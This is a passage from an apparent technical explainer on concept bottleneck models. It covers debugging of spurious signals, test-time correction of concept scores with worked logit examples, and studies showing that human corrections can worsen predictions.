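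Enouen and Galhotra also used the language model GPT-3.5-turbo as the reviewer, which let them add two datasets. On CelebA, where the model must recognise hair colour and gender is the misleading signal, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The edited model's top concepts for dark hair still included "granite", "mirror" and "house". On skin-lesion images with artefacts such as rulers and ink marks, the ranking score rose from 39.3 to 58.0, where 50 is chance.

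### Correcting a single score

A doctor who sees that a model has missed a bone spur can correct that concept's score for one patient without changing the model. Koh and colleagues introduced this kind of correction for concept bottleneck models. If the score changes from c to c*, the logit changes by

w(c* − c)

In the songbird example, "yellow belly" has a weight of 2 and a score of 0.4 for the photograph. Correcting the score to 1 raises the logit by 1.2 for that photograph only. Pruning the concept lowers that photograph's logit by 0.8 and also changes the logit of every other photograph with a nonzero score for the concept.

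The weight gives the exact effect of a correction per unit of score, but which score to correct also depends on how wrong each score is. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that, on two text datasets, using a linear model to choose the concepts to correct worked worse than choosing them at random.

Corrections often help in simulations that replace concept scores with true labels. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which penalises leakage, accuracy rises steadily as more groups of concepts are corrected. The model in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) exceeds 90% accuracy on CUB with a shortened concept list once all scores are correct. These gains probably overstate what a person could achieve by looking at a photograph, because a full set of species-level CUB labels can nearly identify the species.

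Raising the scores of concepts that are truly present can still make a correct prediction wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raises the scores of all concepts labelled as present, then renormalises all the scores. On CUB, this fixed 60.67% of the model's errors but made 9.92% of its correct predictions wrong, raising accuracy from 76.46% to 83.16% overall. Because of the renormalisation, multiplying a concept's weight by the amount added to its score doesn't give the exact change in the logit.

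The formula also covers only the part of the prediction that passes through the named scores. Huang and colleagues found that correcting every concept on CUB helped a concept embedding model less than it helped a standard bottleneck model. This fits the embedding model's use of information that bypasses its scores.

Results with real users are less encouraging. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants made two or three corrections on average. These corrections often made the concept scores more accurate, but the model's predictions got worse in the studies where experts took part or laypeople used an accurate model. Predictions improved or stayed the same only when laypeople used an inaccurate model.

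One reason this can happen is that the other weights were fitted to the uncorrected scores. For a red bird at sunset with a redness score of 2.6 and a lighting score of 2, the model that computes redness − 0.8 × lighting gives 1 and correctly classifies the bird as red. If a user notices that the light has inflated the redness score and corrects it to 1, the average for the red species, the model still subtracts 1.6 for the light. The result is −0.6, so the model classifies the bird as brown.
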